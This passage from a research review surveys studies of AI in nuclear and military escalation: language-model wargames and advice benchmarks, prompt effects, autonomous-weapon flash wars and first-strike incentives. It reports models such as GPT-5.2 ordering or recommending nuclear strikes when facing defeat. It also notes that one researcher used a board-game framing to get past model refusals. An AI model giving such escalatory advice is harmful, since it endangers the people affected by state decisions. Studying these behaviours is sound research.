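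Payne counts any action at 450 or higher as nuclear use. This includes two threats, at 850 and 950, that involve no nuclear explosion, so a game could count as nuclear use even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat without the full territorial effect of nuclear war. If these were three separate games without any strike, nuclear weapons would have been fired in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. That rate would still be very high, but it is safer to say that 95% of games crossed the 450 rung.

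The figure also counts games in which only one side crossed the threshold. The rates for individual models are lower, ranging from 64% to 86%. None of these figures is the probability that a model will recommend a nuclear strike when a government asks it for advice.

### The deadline effect

GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. Its median highest action rose from rung 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900, which lies between the two rungs for threats against cities. It crossed rung 450 in 17% of cases without a deadline and in every case with one.

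In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The deadline did not give the models less time to think. They went through the same three phases in every turn, whether or not the game was about to end, but a loss at the deadline would be final. The closest human parallel is a government facing an ultimatum that expires at midnight, rather than a president with seven minutes to judge a missile warning. The games therefore do not show whether models give worse advice when they have to answer quickly, as they might in a fast crisis.

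The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that defeat meant the end of the regime and that all options must be considered. The scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts of power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

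The mineral game is better evidence for a deadline effect because GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold both times it played, even though the story did not mention nuclear weapons. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 chose de-escalation in early rounds of the first-strike scenario played without an enforced deadline. That would be close to a controlled comparison, but he does not list those rounds among the 21 games. Playing the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would settle whether the deadline causes escalation.

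Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for precise percentages. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models, which may behave differently.

### When the players found a way out

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a game in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

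League and Dawson then gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

Changing the objective therefore altered the outcome, after extra weapons had not been enough to do so. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals researchers set rather than from a disposition of the models. But their evidence is thin, because they ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they do not know which difference explains why their results differ from his.

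A straightforward proposed test is to play one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it has a menu of options. Nobody appears to have published that test yet.

Even if they are right about objectives, this would only partly reassure a government. Real leaders have objectives, and a staff officer asking for advice would probably state them. "How can we settle this dispute on our terms?" is an ordinary question for a planning staff, and an objective of that kind led to nuclear use in League and Dawson's game.

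### Models asked to recommend

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested advice more directly. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended what a government should do. The escalation scenarios had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

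No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

The answers often changed between runs, with all five runs matching on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one in five answers to the same question, and three officers each ask it once, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will get that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one.

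The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

An earlier CSIS benchmark, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, tested seven models on a broader range of foreign policy questions, using 400 scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models were most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a model can tend to recommend American military action while rarely recommending American nuclear threats. But they make it unwise to call a model "hawkish" or "pro-American" based on one set of questions.

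Neither benchmark establishes how often a model should recommend force. Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios no correct answers and have no human answers for comparison. Without these, a nuclear threat in 20% of answers is hard to interpret, because experts might choose it in 5% of the same scenarios or in 30%. The options also left out steps a real adviser would probably suggest, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 19% of answers.

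### How much the set-up matters

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast nine models as strategic advisers and got far more extreme results. Each model advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round game. Alpha had nuclear weapons, its rival had none, and a launch would win the game at once with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

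Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs of every scenario, even when Alpha was going to win anyway. Claude models were more hesitant, and their answers depended on the language. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese texts describe nuclear weapons more in terms of their victims. This is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data.

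A further test is more relevant to anyone who writes instructions for such a system. When Touchent told the model to write out all its analysis in English, the launch rate for the same English question rose from 40% to 93%. When he specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Neither instruction contained any information about the crisis. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but a gap as large as 93% to 37% is very unlikely to be chance.

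GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which shows how little one result reveals about a model.

| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Crossed the 450 rung in 17% of cases |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader | Crossed the 450 rung in 100% of cases |
| Touchent | Adviser to a side that cannot suffer retaliation | Recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs |
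| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Some of this evidence shows GPT-5.2 escalating, and some shows it avoiding nuclear war. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers told the model and what they counted as winning, although the measures were not identical and settings such as the amount of reasoning may also have differed.

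### Reducing escalation

If instructions can make a model more likely to choose force, other instructions can presumably make it less likely to. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 with a simplified version of the game by Rivera and colleagues. They used only the neutral scenario and a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They ran each version ten times.

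One method was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
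| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8%. The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation with the original instructions, or about six across all ten runs.

The effect of temperature suggests that much of the escalation came from unlikely answers that random sampling occasionally picked. Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often. Of its nuclear answers, 78% came from questions on which it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. But a lower temperature only makes a model give its most likely answer more often. If that answer is to strike, as it was for several models in Touchent's game, a lower temperature would make strikes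 more frequent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user without technical training can reduce escalation in such games. They are weaker grounds for trusting a model in a crisis, because all versions still escalated somewhat over the 14 days and the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Advice that always avoids force would score very well in this game and could still be bad advice to a country facing an invasion. A hurried officer can also leave out the few words that reduce a model's escalation, or replace them with a demand for victory.

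### What the games can tell a government

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data on the models but little evidence of how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation. Both are right that such games are of limited use for predicting wars. But the objection has less force when a government is considering a model as an adviser, because it then needs data on the model.

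Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record would learn only the exaggeration.

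This is compatible with League and Dawson's explanation, since the training texts could supply the escalatory moves and an objective such as winning could determine when a model uses them. But if training is the main cause, developers would have to change the models, whereas users could fix much of the problem by asking better questions if the main cause is the objectives.

The lack of real stakes in these experiments may matter less for models than for human players. People know that nobody will die in a game, so they may take risks that they would avoid in office. A model receives only text in either case, and would have nothing more at stake in a real crisis. However, its answer could change depending on whether the text describes a game. Touchent presented his scenario as an academic board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly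 about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore come from a framing that made the models more willing to answer, and a real request might produce a refusal or more cautious advice. A real request might also go to a military version of the model with different instructions and secret documents, which none of these experiments tested.

How often people follow the advice, the other half of the opening formula, has hardly been studied in crises. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Choosing a donation is very different from choosing whether to threaten a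 nuclear strike, but the result is a reason not to assume that people do what a model they find convincing recommends.

A model can also influence a decision without persuading the leader. Staff may use it to draft the leader's list of options. If the list omits a private message to the other side, the leader may never consider sending one, even if free to reject every recommendation.

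## How autonomous weapons can speed up escalation

When a language model recommends a strike, somebody still has to order it, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no further order once a person has activated it. If two rivals deploy such weapons in the same area, each side's machines can respond to the other's, and the exchange may go through several rounds before anyone on either side understands what is happening. Writers who fear this outcome call it a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

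### A loop between two machines

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a hypothetical setting in which this could happen. China has sent ships, underwater vessels and aircraft, many of them uncrewed or autonomous, to contested waters in the South China Sea. The United States responds with a carrier strike group and its own uncrewed craft, crowding the area. The table below continues the scenario with hypothetical events and times.

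| Seconds | What the machines do | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An American drone mistakes sunlight on the water for a rocket's flame and switches on its targeting radar | Nothing |
| 10 | A Chinese drone boat detects the radar, classifies it as the start of an attack and fires at the drone | Nothing |
| 20 | Other American drones fire at the boat | A first alert appears on a screen |
| 30 | Chinese boats nearby fire at every American drone in range | An officer asks whether the alert is real |
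| 40 to 110 | A new reply follows every ten seconds | Officers on both sides work out what has happened |
| 120 | The machines stop firing | Orders to stop reach the machines |

After the first mistake, every machine works as its designers intended. A better sensor would have prevented this exchange, but a sudden turn by one drone could start another exchange.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, could speed up escalation in a crisis. The Pentagon had demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones the year before. Altmann and Sauer accept that people can supervise such weapons when they can take a few seconds to communicate and a few minutes to think without losing the fight. But if two swarms are close together in a severe crisis, each has to react to signs of attack within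 a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive to fire. A reflection, an unexpected movement or a malfunction could then set off an exchange of fire that neither government wanted.

Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can rehearse an encounter between two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons, because the swarms first meet in the crisis itself. In the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, missile flight times of 10 to 30 minutes gave officers time to recheck the warning. Altmann and Sauer fear that autonomous weapons would remove this time for checking from conventional clashes.

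Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, had reached a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) by asking what happens when a single weapon fails. He measures the danger by how much damage the weapon could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how hazardous its task is and how long the correction takes. A person in the loop can stop a failing weapon before its next shot, but a person on the loop first has to notice the failure, understand it and get a command through. With a person out of the loop, the weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Weapons of the same type may also share a flaw, so many could fail at once.

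Rival armed forces keep their software secret from each other, so neither side can predict how their autonomous weapons will interact. This secrecy makes accidents more likely, but armed forces have a good reason for it. An enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can also exploit it, for example by luring it into firing at a decoy.

These are arguments about what could happen. No exchange of this kind between two rivals' autonomous weapons appears to have taken place.

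### When faster replies are dangerous

The size of the danger depends on whether each reply is stronger or weaker than the action it answers. A simple model shows this:

*level after n replies = starting level × gⁿ*

*n = time people need to stop the exchange ÷ time between replies*

Here *g* is the strength of a reply compared with the action before it. Suppose replies come every 10 seconds and people need 120 seconds to stop them, which allows 12 replies. If each reply is 20% stronger than the last action (*g* = 1.2), the fighting reaches about 8.9 times its starting level by the time people can stop it. If each is 20% weaker (*g* = 0.8), it falls to about 0.07 times that level in the same period.

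| Time between replies | Replies in 120 seconds | Final level if g = 1.2 | Final level if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 10 seconds | 12 | 8.9 | 0.07 |
| 5 seconds | 24 | 80 | 0.005 |

Speed is dangerous when replies amplify. When they weaken, faster machines end the fighting sooner.

In the model, if someone on each side needs 20 seconds to approve every reply, the interval between replies grows from 10 to 30 seconds and the final level drops from 8.9 to 2.1. The level drops even if both people approve everything, because the delay gives other officers more time to work out how to stop the exchange.

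The two sides can have different values of *g*. If one side's replies are 20% stronger than the attacks they answer and the other's are 20% weaker, each pair of replies multiplies the level of fighting by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 12 replies, or six pairs, the fighting has fallen to 78% of its starting level. One cautious side can therefore keep the exchange from growing, although it may lose more drones by holding back.

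People largely decide *g* in advance, through the rules and goals they give the software. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton, explains why *g* could exceed 1. A military system would probably be designed to maximise its side's chance of winning. Its best immediate move may then be to hit harder, even if both sides end up worse off when both do so. Brown and his co-authors compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose what is best for themselves do worse than if they had cooperated. A different rule, such as "shoot down missiles but never fire at the ship that launched them", would keep *g* close to zero.

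Salvos cannot keep growing for long in a real fight, because weapons run out. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in the area, the first salvo is 10 missiles, and *g* is 1.2. For the eighth reply, 80 seconds in, the side that fired first would need 43 missiles but have only 25 left. The shortage would prevent the ninefold increase, but the two sides would still have fired about 190 missiles in 80 seconds.

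Distance can also slow escalation. A missile that travels 300 metres a second takes more than five minutes to cover 100 km. If the software on both sides fires back only when a missile hits something, officers have those minutes to intervene. If it fires back as soon as it detects a launch, the distance gives them hardly any extra time. The most dangerous arrangement is therefore many weapons at close range, controlled by software that responds to warnings instead of hits.

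### The flash crash of 2010

The usual evidence that such a loop can occur comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 an automated program took 20 minutes to carry out a large sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, passed the falling contracts back and forth, which pushed prices down further. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writes that the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% in five minutes and that investors lost about $1 trillion, although the percentage probably includes some losses from earlier that day. Prices recovered most of the fall in less than an hour.

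Investigators disagree about the cause of the crash. An official inquiry blamed the large sale and the programs' reaction to it. In 2015 the American government charged a London trader with manipulating the market and held him partly responsible. Scharre thinks that several causes probably combined and that the algorithms at least made the crash worse. If manipulation contributed, the military parallel is more worrying, because a third party could try to trigger a fight between two rivals' autonomous weapons.

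Human investors also deepened the fall that day by selling their shares when they saw prices collapse. Similarly, a commander in a crisis who regains control halfway through an exchange and sees burning ships may order a stronger reply than the software would have chosen.

Another market accident shows that a feedback loop can get out of control even when it is slow. Altmann and Sauer recount how two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon in April 2011 and, over several weeks, drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The prices rose slowly enough for a person to have stopped them at any time, but nobody was watching until one of the sellers noticed and stepped in.

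War differs from the 2010 stock market crash in several ways, some of which seem to make war more dangerous. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, and automatic halts called "circuit breakers" kept that crash from spreading. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack these fail-safes. No higher authority can suspend fighting between two governments, so they would have to arrange any automatic pauses themselves. Share prices also recovered within the hour, whereas the loss of a ship can't be reversed, and its crew's deaths may keep a crisis going for weeks.

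Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can place another order almost instantly and at almost no cost, but a drone has to fly to its target and can use each missile only once. Rival weapons also seldom encounter each other, whereas trading programs interact millions of times a day.

That rarity makes it harder to learn from failures. Circuit breakers stop trading in a handful of shares on an average day, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times, so regulators have many failures to study. Armed forces may discover how their weapons interact with a rival's only during a real crisis. The flash crash is good evidence that competing programs can amplify each other's reactions faster than people can respond, but it doesn't show how likely weapons are to do the same.

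### The RAND wargame

Some evidence comes from wargames in which people command such weapons. In 2020, the American research institute RAND described one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study of conventional crises and conflicts by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. The players had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also found that players could signal their commitment to the fight by giving their machines more autonomy. This is dangerous because it also removes the players' chance to hold back the next reply. Players may therefore have the least control over their weapons when both sides are trying hardest to look determined.

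RAand attributes such escalation partly to speed, but also to the differences between how machines and humans make decisions, and to armed forces' lack of experience with these machines. It expects machines to be particularly poor at recognising signals meant to calm a conflict. For example, if a ship turns away as a concession, a human captain on the other side might understand and stop firing, but software that detects only a ship within range would keep firing.

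RAND calls the study exploratory, and its findings come from a single game. The designers of a wargame decide how quickly the machines act and what happens when they meet, so escalation caused by speed partly reflects their assumptions. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with fast and slow machines. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends experimental wargames for this reason, because they have simpler rules than traditional games and vary one factor at a time, which allows dozens or even hundreds of repetitions. The RAND game is a useful warning that speed can make players lose control, but it cannot show how often this would happen.

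### The Hoover Institution games

Stanford's Hoover Institution has run games that are closer to an experiment. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares the results for 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those for language models. The teams advised an American president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which a carrier strike group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

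In the first part, each team recommended rules for a new AI weapon. Teams could advise against using the weapon, allow it only to pick out targets, or let it operate fully automatically. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or little. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices.

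It would be alarming if experts ignored a weapon's accuracy when deciding how much freedom to give it, but the experiment could have detected only a large difference because only about 24 of the 48 teams saw each version. Two of the three language models that played the same game, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were more likely than the experts to use the weapon for targeting. This could matter if officers asked a model how to set the rules.

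In the second part, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The teams then had to plan a response to China, which in some games wanted to escalate and in others wanted to keep things as they were. China's attitude affected the teams' choices. The probability of aggressive action in the second part was 94% among teams that had acted aggressively in the first, and still 65% among those that had taken steps to de-escalate.

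The results don't establish that the accident made cautious teams aggressive, because every team experienced the misfire, leaving no comparison group. The available options also changed between the two parts, which alone could have raised the share of aggressive choices.

Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), published by Vox, is a journalist's account of playing on the Chinese side in a later version of the exercise, in the autumn of 2025. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests and would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. All the groups allowed it only with a person in the loop, and kept that restriction however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system still malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing several people. American ships began joint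 patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the two sides came close to war.

Even a system that is 95% accurate would be likely to make a mistake in a crowded strait, where it would have to judge many objects. If it judged 20, each with an independent 5% chance of error, there would be a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

The designers scripted the malfunction in both versions, so the games provide no evidence about how often AI weapons misfire or whether a person in the loop would prevent it. Keating's account is also one participant's report rather than a set of results. The games do illustrate how a crisis can escalate without machines reacting to each other. One machine makes a mistake within seconds, and angry governments then escalate over days.

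### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre examines how American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003 a battery misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have exposed the mistake, but it worked badly, as it had in many exercises. The Patriot was in manual mode, but the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot, which killed the crew of the aircraft.

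An operator in this position believes that the missile may be heading for the battery. At 500 metres a second, a missile 10 km away will arrive in 20 seconds. The operator can overrule the computer, but must do so almost immediately, without leaving the screen, and at the risk of dying if the computer is right. An army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Training can reduce such trust, but it cannot give the operator more time to decide.

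The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so this step allowed it to fire immediately. The operator did not know or had forgotten which mode it was in. The Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established exactly why it homed in on that aircraft.

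Putting a person in charge of the second battery did not help, because the operator misunderstood what the command would do. To hold a weapon's fire, a supervisor has to know what state the weapon is in, which is easy to lose track of during an alarm.

The shootdowns accounted for two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18%. But they were extremely rare relative to the number of opportunities for such a mistake, which was possibly in the millions, as the army had 60 batteries in the field while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Scharre explains both figures with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, even very unlikely failures will eventually happen if there are enough opportunities. A long crisis with drones on constant patrol would create many opportunities for such failures.

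Scharre points out that human operators regained control quickly once they knew something was wrong, so neither mistake turned into a series of shootdowns. The British and the US Navy also had no reason to shoot back. In a tense crisis, the aircraft shot down might belong to a rival whose air defences were ready to respond to a first shot.

### Reasons to expect restraint

The record of automatic ship defences is the best practical argument against fears of a flash war. Navies have used them against incoming missiles for decades, and none is known to have set off a runaway exchange of fire. Altmann and Sauer describe such systems as repeating pre-programmed actions within tight limits. They say the systems target objects rather than people and operate from a fixed position, a ship or a trailer.

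The record is reassuring about weapons that work this way. A gun that destroys an incoming missile gives the other side's machines little to respond to, so its *g* in the model is close to zero. The record contains much less evidence about drones that search a wide area and attack crewed vehicles, and ship defences have rarely faced a rival's automatic weapons at close range. Some automatic defences can already fire at the source of an attack, which gives the other side something to respond to.

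Altmann and Sauer concede that no escalation loop can form if only one side has autonomous weapons. Most recent wars have not tested their argument, because the armed forces using AI were usually much stronger or much weaker than their opponents. The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 is a closer test. Keating says it was probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used weapons with some AI. It ended without a general war, which is mildly encouraging. But a weapon can use AI for steering while a person still chooses the target, so the conflict may not have fully tested the argument.

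Commanders may also refuse to give up control. Keating quotes Michael Horowitz, who wrote in 2019 that few things matter more to armed forces in a crisis than "informational awareness and control over decisions". The groups in the Hoover game were cautious, which fits this view, though they were in a conference room with no real ships at risk.

In some situations, however, commanders have reasons to give up control over the decision to fire. Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with ships programmed to fire at any Soviet vessel that tried to cross it. If Soviet leaders had believed this, they might have been more likely to turn their ships back, just as a driver playing chicken can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But Kennedy would have had to trust the machines not to make a mistake, and he could not have changed his mind when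 a particular ship approached.

Jamming is a more ordinary reason to make weapons autonomous. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes another RAND game, a ground battle between American and Russian companies. It found that remotely controlled vehicles had weaknesses an enemy could easily exploit, and that autonomous and crewed vehicles did better. A commander who wants to keep a person in the loop may therefore have to choose between an autonomous vehicle and one that stops working when the enemy cuts the link. The players also discussed which limitations engineers would have to fix before commanders would be likely to accept a system. Commanders' reluctance may partly reflect the weapons' current faults and could fade as the weapons improve. Fear of a rival's faster weapons adds to the pressure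 to adopt them.

### When nobody is on board

Losing an uncrewed craft may create less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. According to The Forge, an Australian military journal, supporters of autonomous weapons consider them non-escalatory for this reason, while critics think they make unintended escalation more likely.

The best-known case supports the argument that shooting down an unmanned aircraft is less likely to cause escalation than shooting down a crewed one. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes on Iranian targets but called them off shortly before they were due to begin. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He would have found it much harder to cancel the strikes if the Iranian missile had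 killed an American crew.

The case concerns the value of what was lost and is little evidence about machine speed. The drone was unarmed, people on the Iranian side decided to fire, and the American reply took hours to prepare. If the drone had been part of an armed swarm with permission to defend itself, other drones might have attacked the Iranian battery and killed its crew before Trump heard about the incident. The restraint also depended on Trump having time to weigh 150 lives against one aircraft.

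Losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot, and this affects behaviour before a clash as well. A government may send drones closer to a rival's coast than it would send pilots, and the rival may be quicker to shoot at them. This could produce more incidents, each less likely to bring retaliation. If there are three times as many incidents and each is half as likely to lead to a serious clash, the total risk still rises by about half. The RAND game also suggested that uncrewed forces may deter an attack less well than crewed ones. Soldiers deter partly because an attacker knows that killing them is likely to bring a harsh response.

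Very fast escalation also does not require fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the leaders of the United States and China authorise a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024, although neither side has deployed such weapons. The story is not evidence of how likely this is, but *Preventing a flash war* describes how something similar could begin. An AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the narrow strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several responses. The commander has minutes to choose one and no time to verify the warning. If commanders on both sides accept such recommendations without checking them, the exchange works as if the two AI systems were responding directly to each other, but with more time between moves.

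### What is in use in late 2026

The autonomous weapons whose use is easiest to verify are defensive and mostly old. A background essay from the Hoover Institution (November 2025) listed the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, smart anti-ship mines and the army's Patriot as still in service. All three can attack targets without further human action. The Close-In Weapon System is a rapid-firing gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles.

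Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, and Altmann and Sauer wrote a year later that they were not yet operational. This is consistent with the essay's list because Altmann and Sauer regard the defences on it as "automatic" precursors. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that can operate unsupervised for long periods in changing surroundings and attack many types of target, including people.

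*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, also stresses that weapons able to kill without supervision are not new. It argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into many more military settings, since earlier autonomous systems worked within narrower limits. According to Keating, the United States is developing fleets of small, cheap drones with AI to help stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such fleets would be much closer than a ship's gun to what Altmann and Sauer feared, but their development does not prove that the drones already choose their own targets in combat.

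It would be hard to prove that a drone was acting autonomously, even after capturing it. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, and that the difference could be a single checkbox in the software. A Patriot battery also looks the same in manual and auto-fire mode. This limits the signalling that players in RAND's wargame attempted. A government can announce that it has given its weapons more autonomy, or that a person still approves every shot, but its rival has no easy way to check.

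## How rivals' fears turn faster AI into pressure to act first

A country can frighten its rival without deploying any autonomous weapons. Suppose it builds software that only gathers data, and uses the data to locate the rival's missile launchers. Its leaders may want only early warning of an attack. But the rival was counting on those launchers to survive a first strike, so the rival's leaders now have to consider how long they can safely wait before using them.

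### When fear alone can justify an attack

Thomas Schelling, the economist whose paper Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis, called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he guesses that the householder thinks this.

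A government that can strike first or wait faces a similar choice. Let *p* be the chance, in its leaders' view, that the rival is about to attack. If the rival is, striking first avoids some damage, *D*. If the rival is not, striking first starts an unnecessary war, which costs *C*. Striking first is the better bet only if *p × D* is greater than *(1 − p) × C*, which means

*p > C ÷ (C + D)*

If *C* is 90 and *D* is 10, leaders would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming before they struck first. If *D* rises to 60, they would only have to be more than 60% sure. A level of fear that was previously too low to justify attacking is now high enough, even though the rival is no more hostile.

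The fear is also self-reinforcing. Suppose the leaders put the chance of an attack at 50%, which is below both the old and new thresholds for striking. They then realise that the rival is making the same calculation and that its threshold has fallen too, so they raise their estimate to 65%. That is above the new threshold, so they strike, though they would still have waited under the old one.

Real leaders don't decide like this, and the model leaves out options between striking and waiting, such as dispersing forces or telephoning the other side. Nuclear war would also cost far more than the model assumes here. If *C* is 990, raising *D* from 10 to 60 lowers the threshold only from 99% to 94%. A rival's secure second-strike capability keeps the threshold high in this way, because it makes any war ruinous and leaves little to gain from going first. The worrying technologies are those that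 seem to offer an escape from retaliation, since they both raise *D* and lower *C*.

### Finding missiles that are meant to hide

AI that could find the missiles a state hides on trucks and submarines would raise *D* for both sides. The side using the AI could destroy more of the weapons that threaten it, and the other side would risk losing more of its own by waiting.

Michael Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. He adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give warning when a missile submarine passed. An American research project pursued a similar goal in the late 1980s, when it tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into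 plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers (Geist and Lohn 2018, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*).

Finding a launcher is only part of the job, because it can drive away before a weapon arrives. It could be anywhere within an area of

*π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²*

A truck moving at 30 km an hour can travel 5 km in ten minutes, so the attacker has to cover about 79 square km. In two minutes it can travel only 1 km, which reduces the area to about 3 square km. Better software can make the last sighting more recent, but it cannot shorten the weapon's flight.

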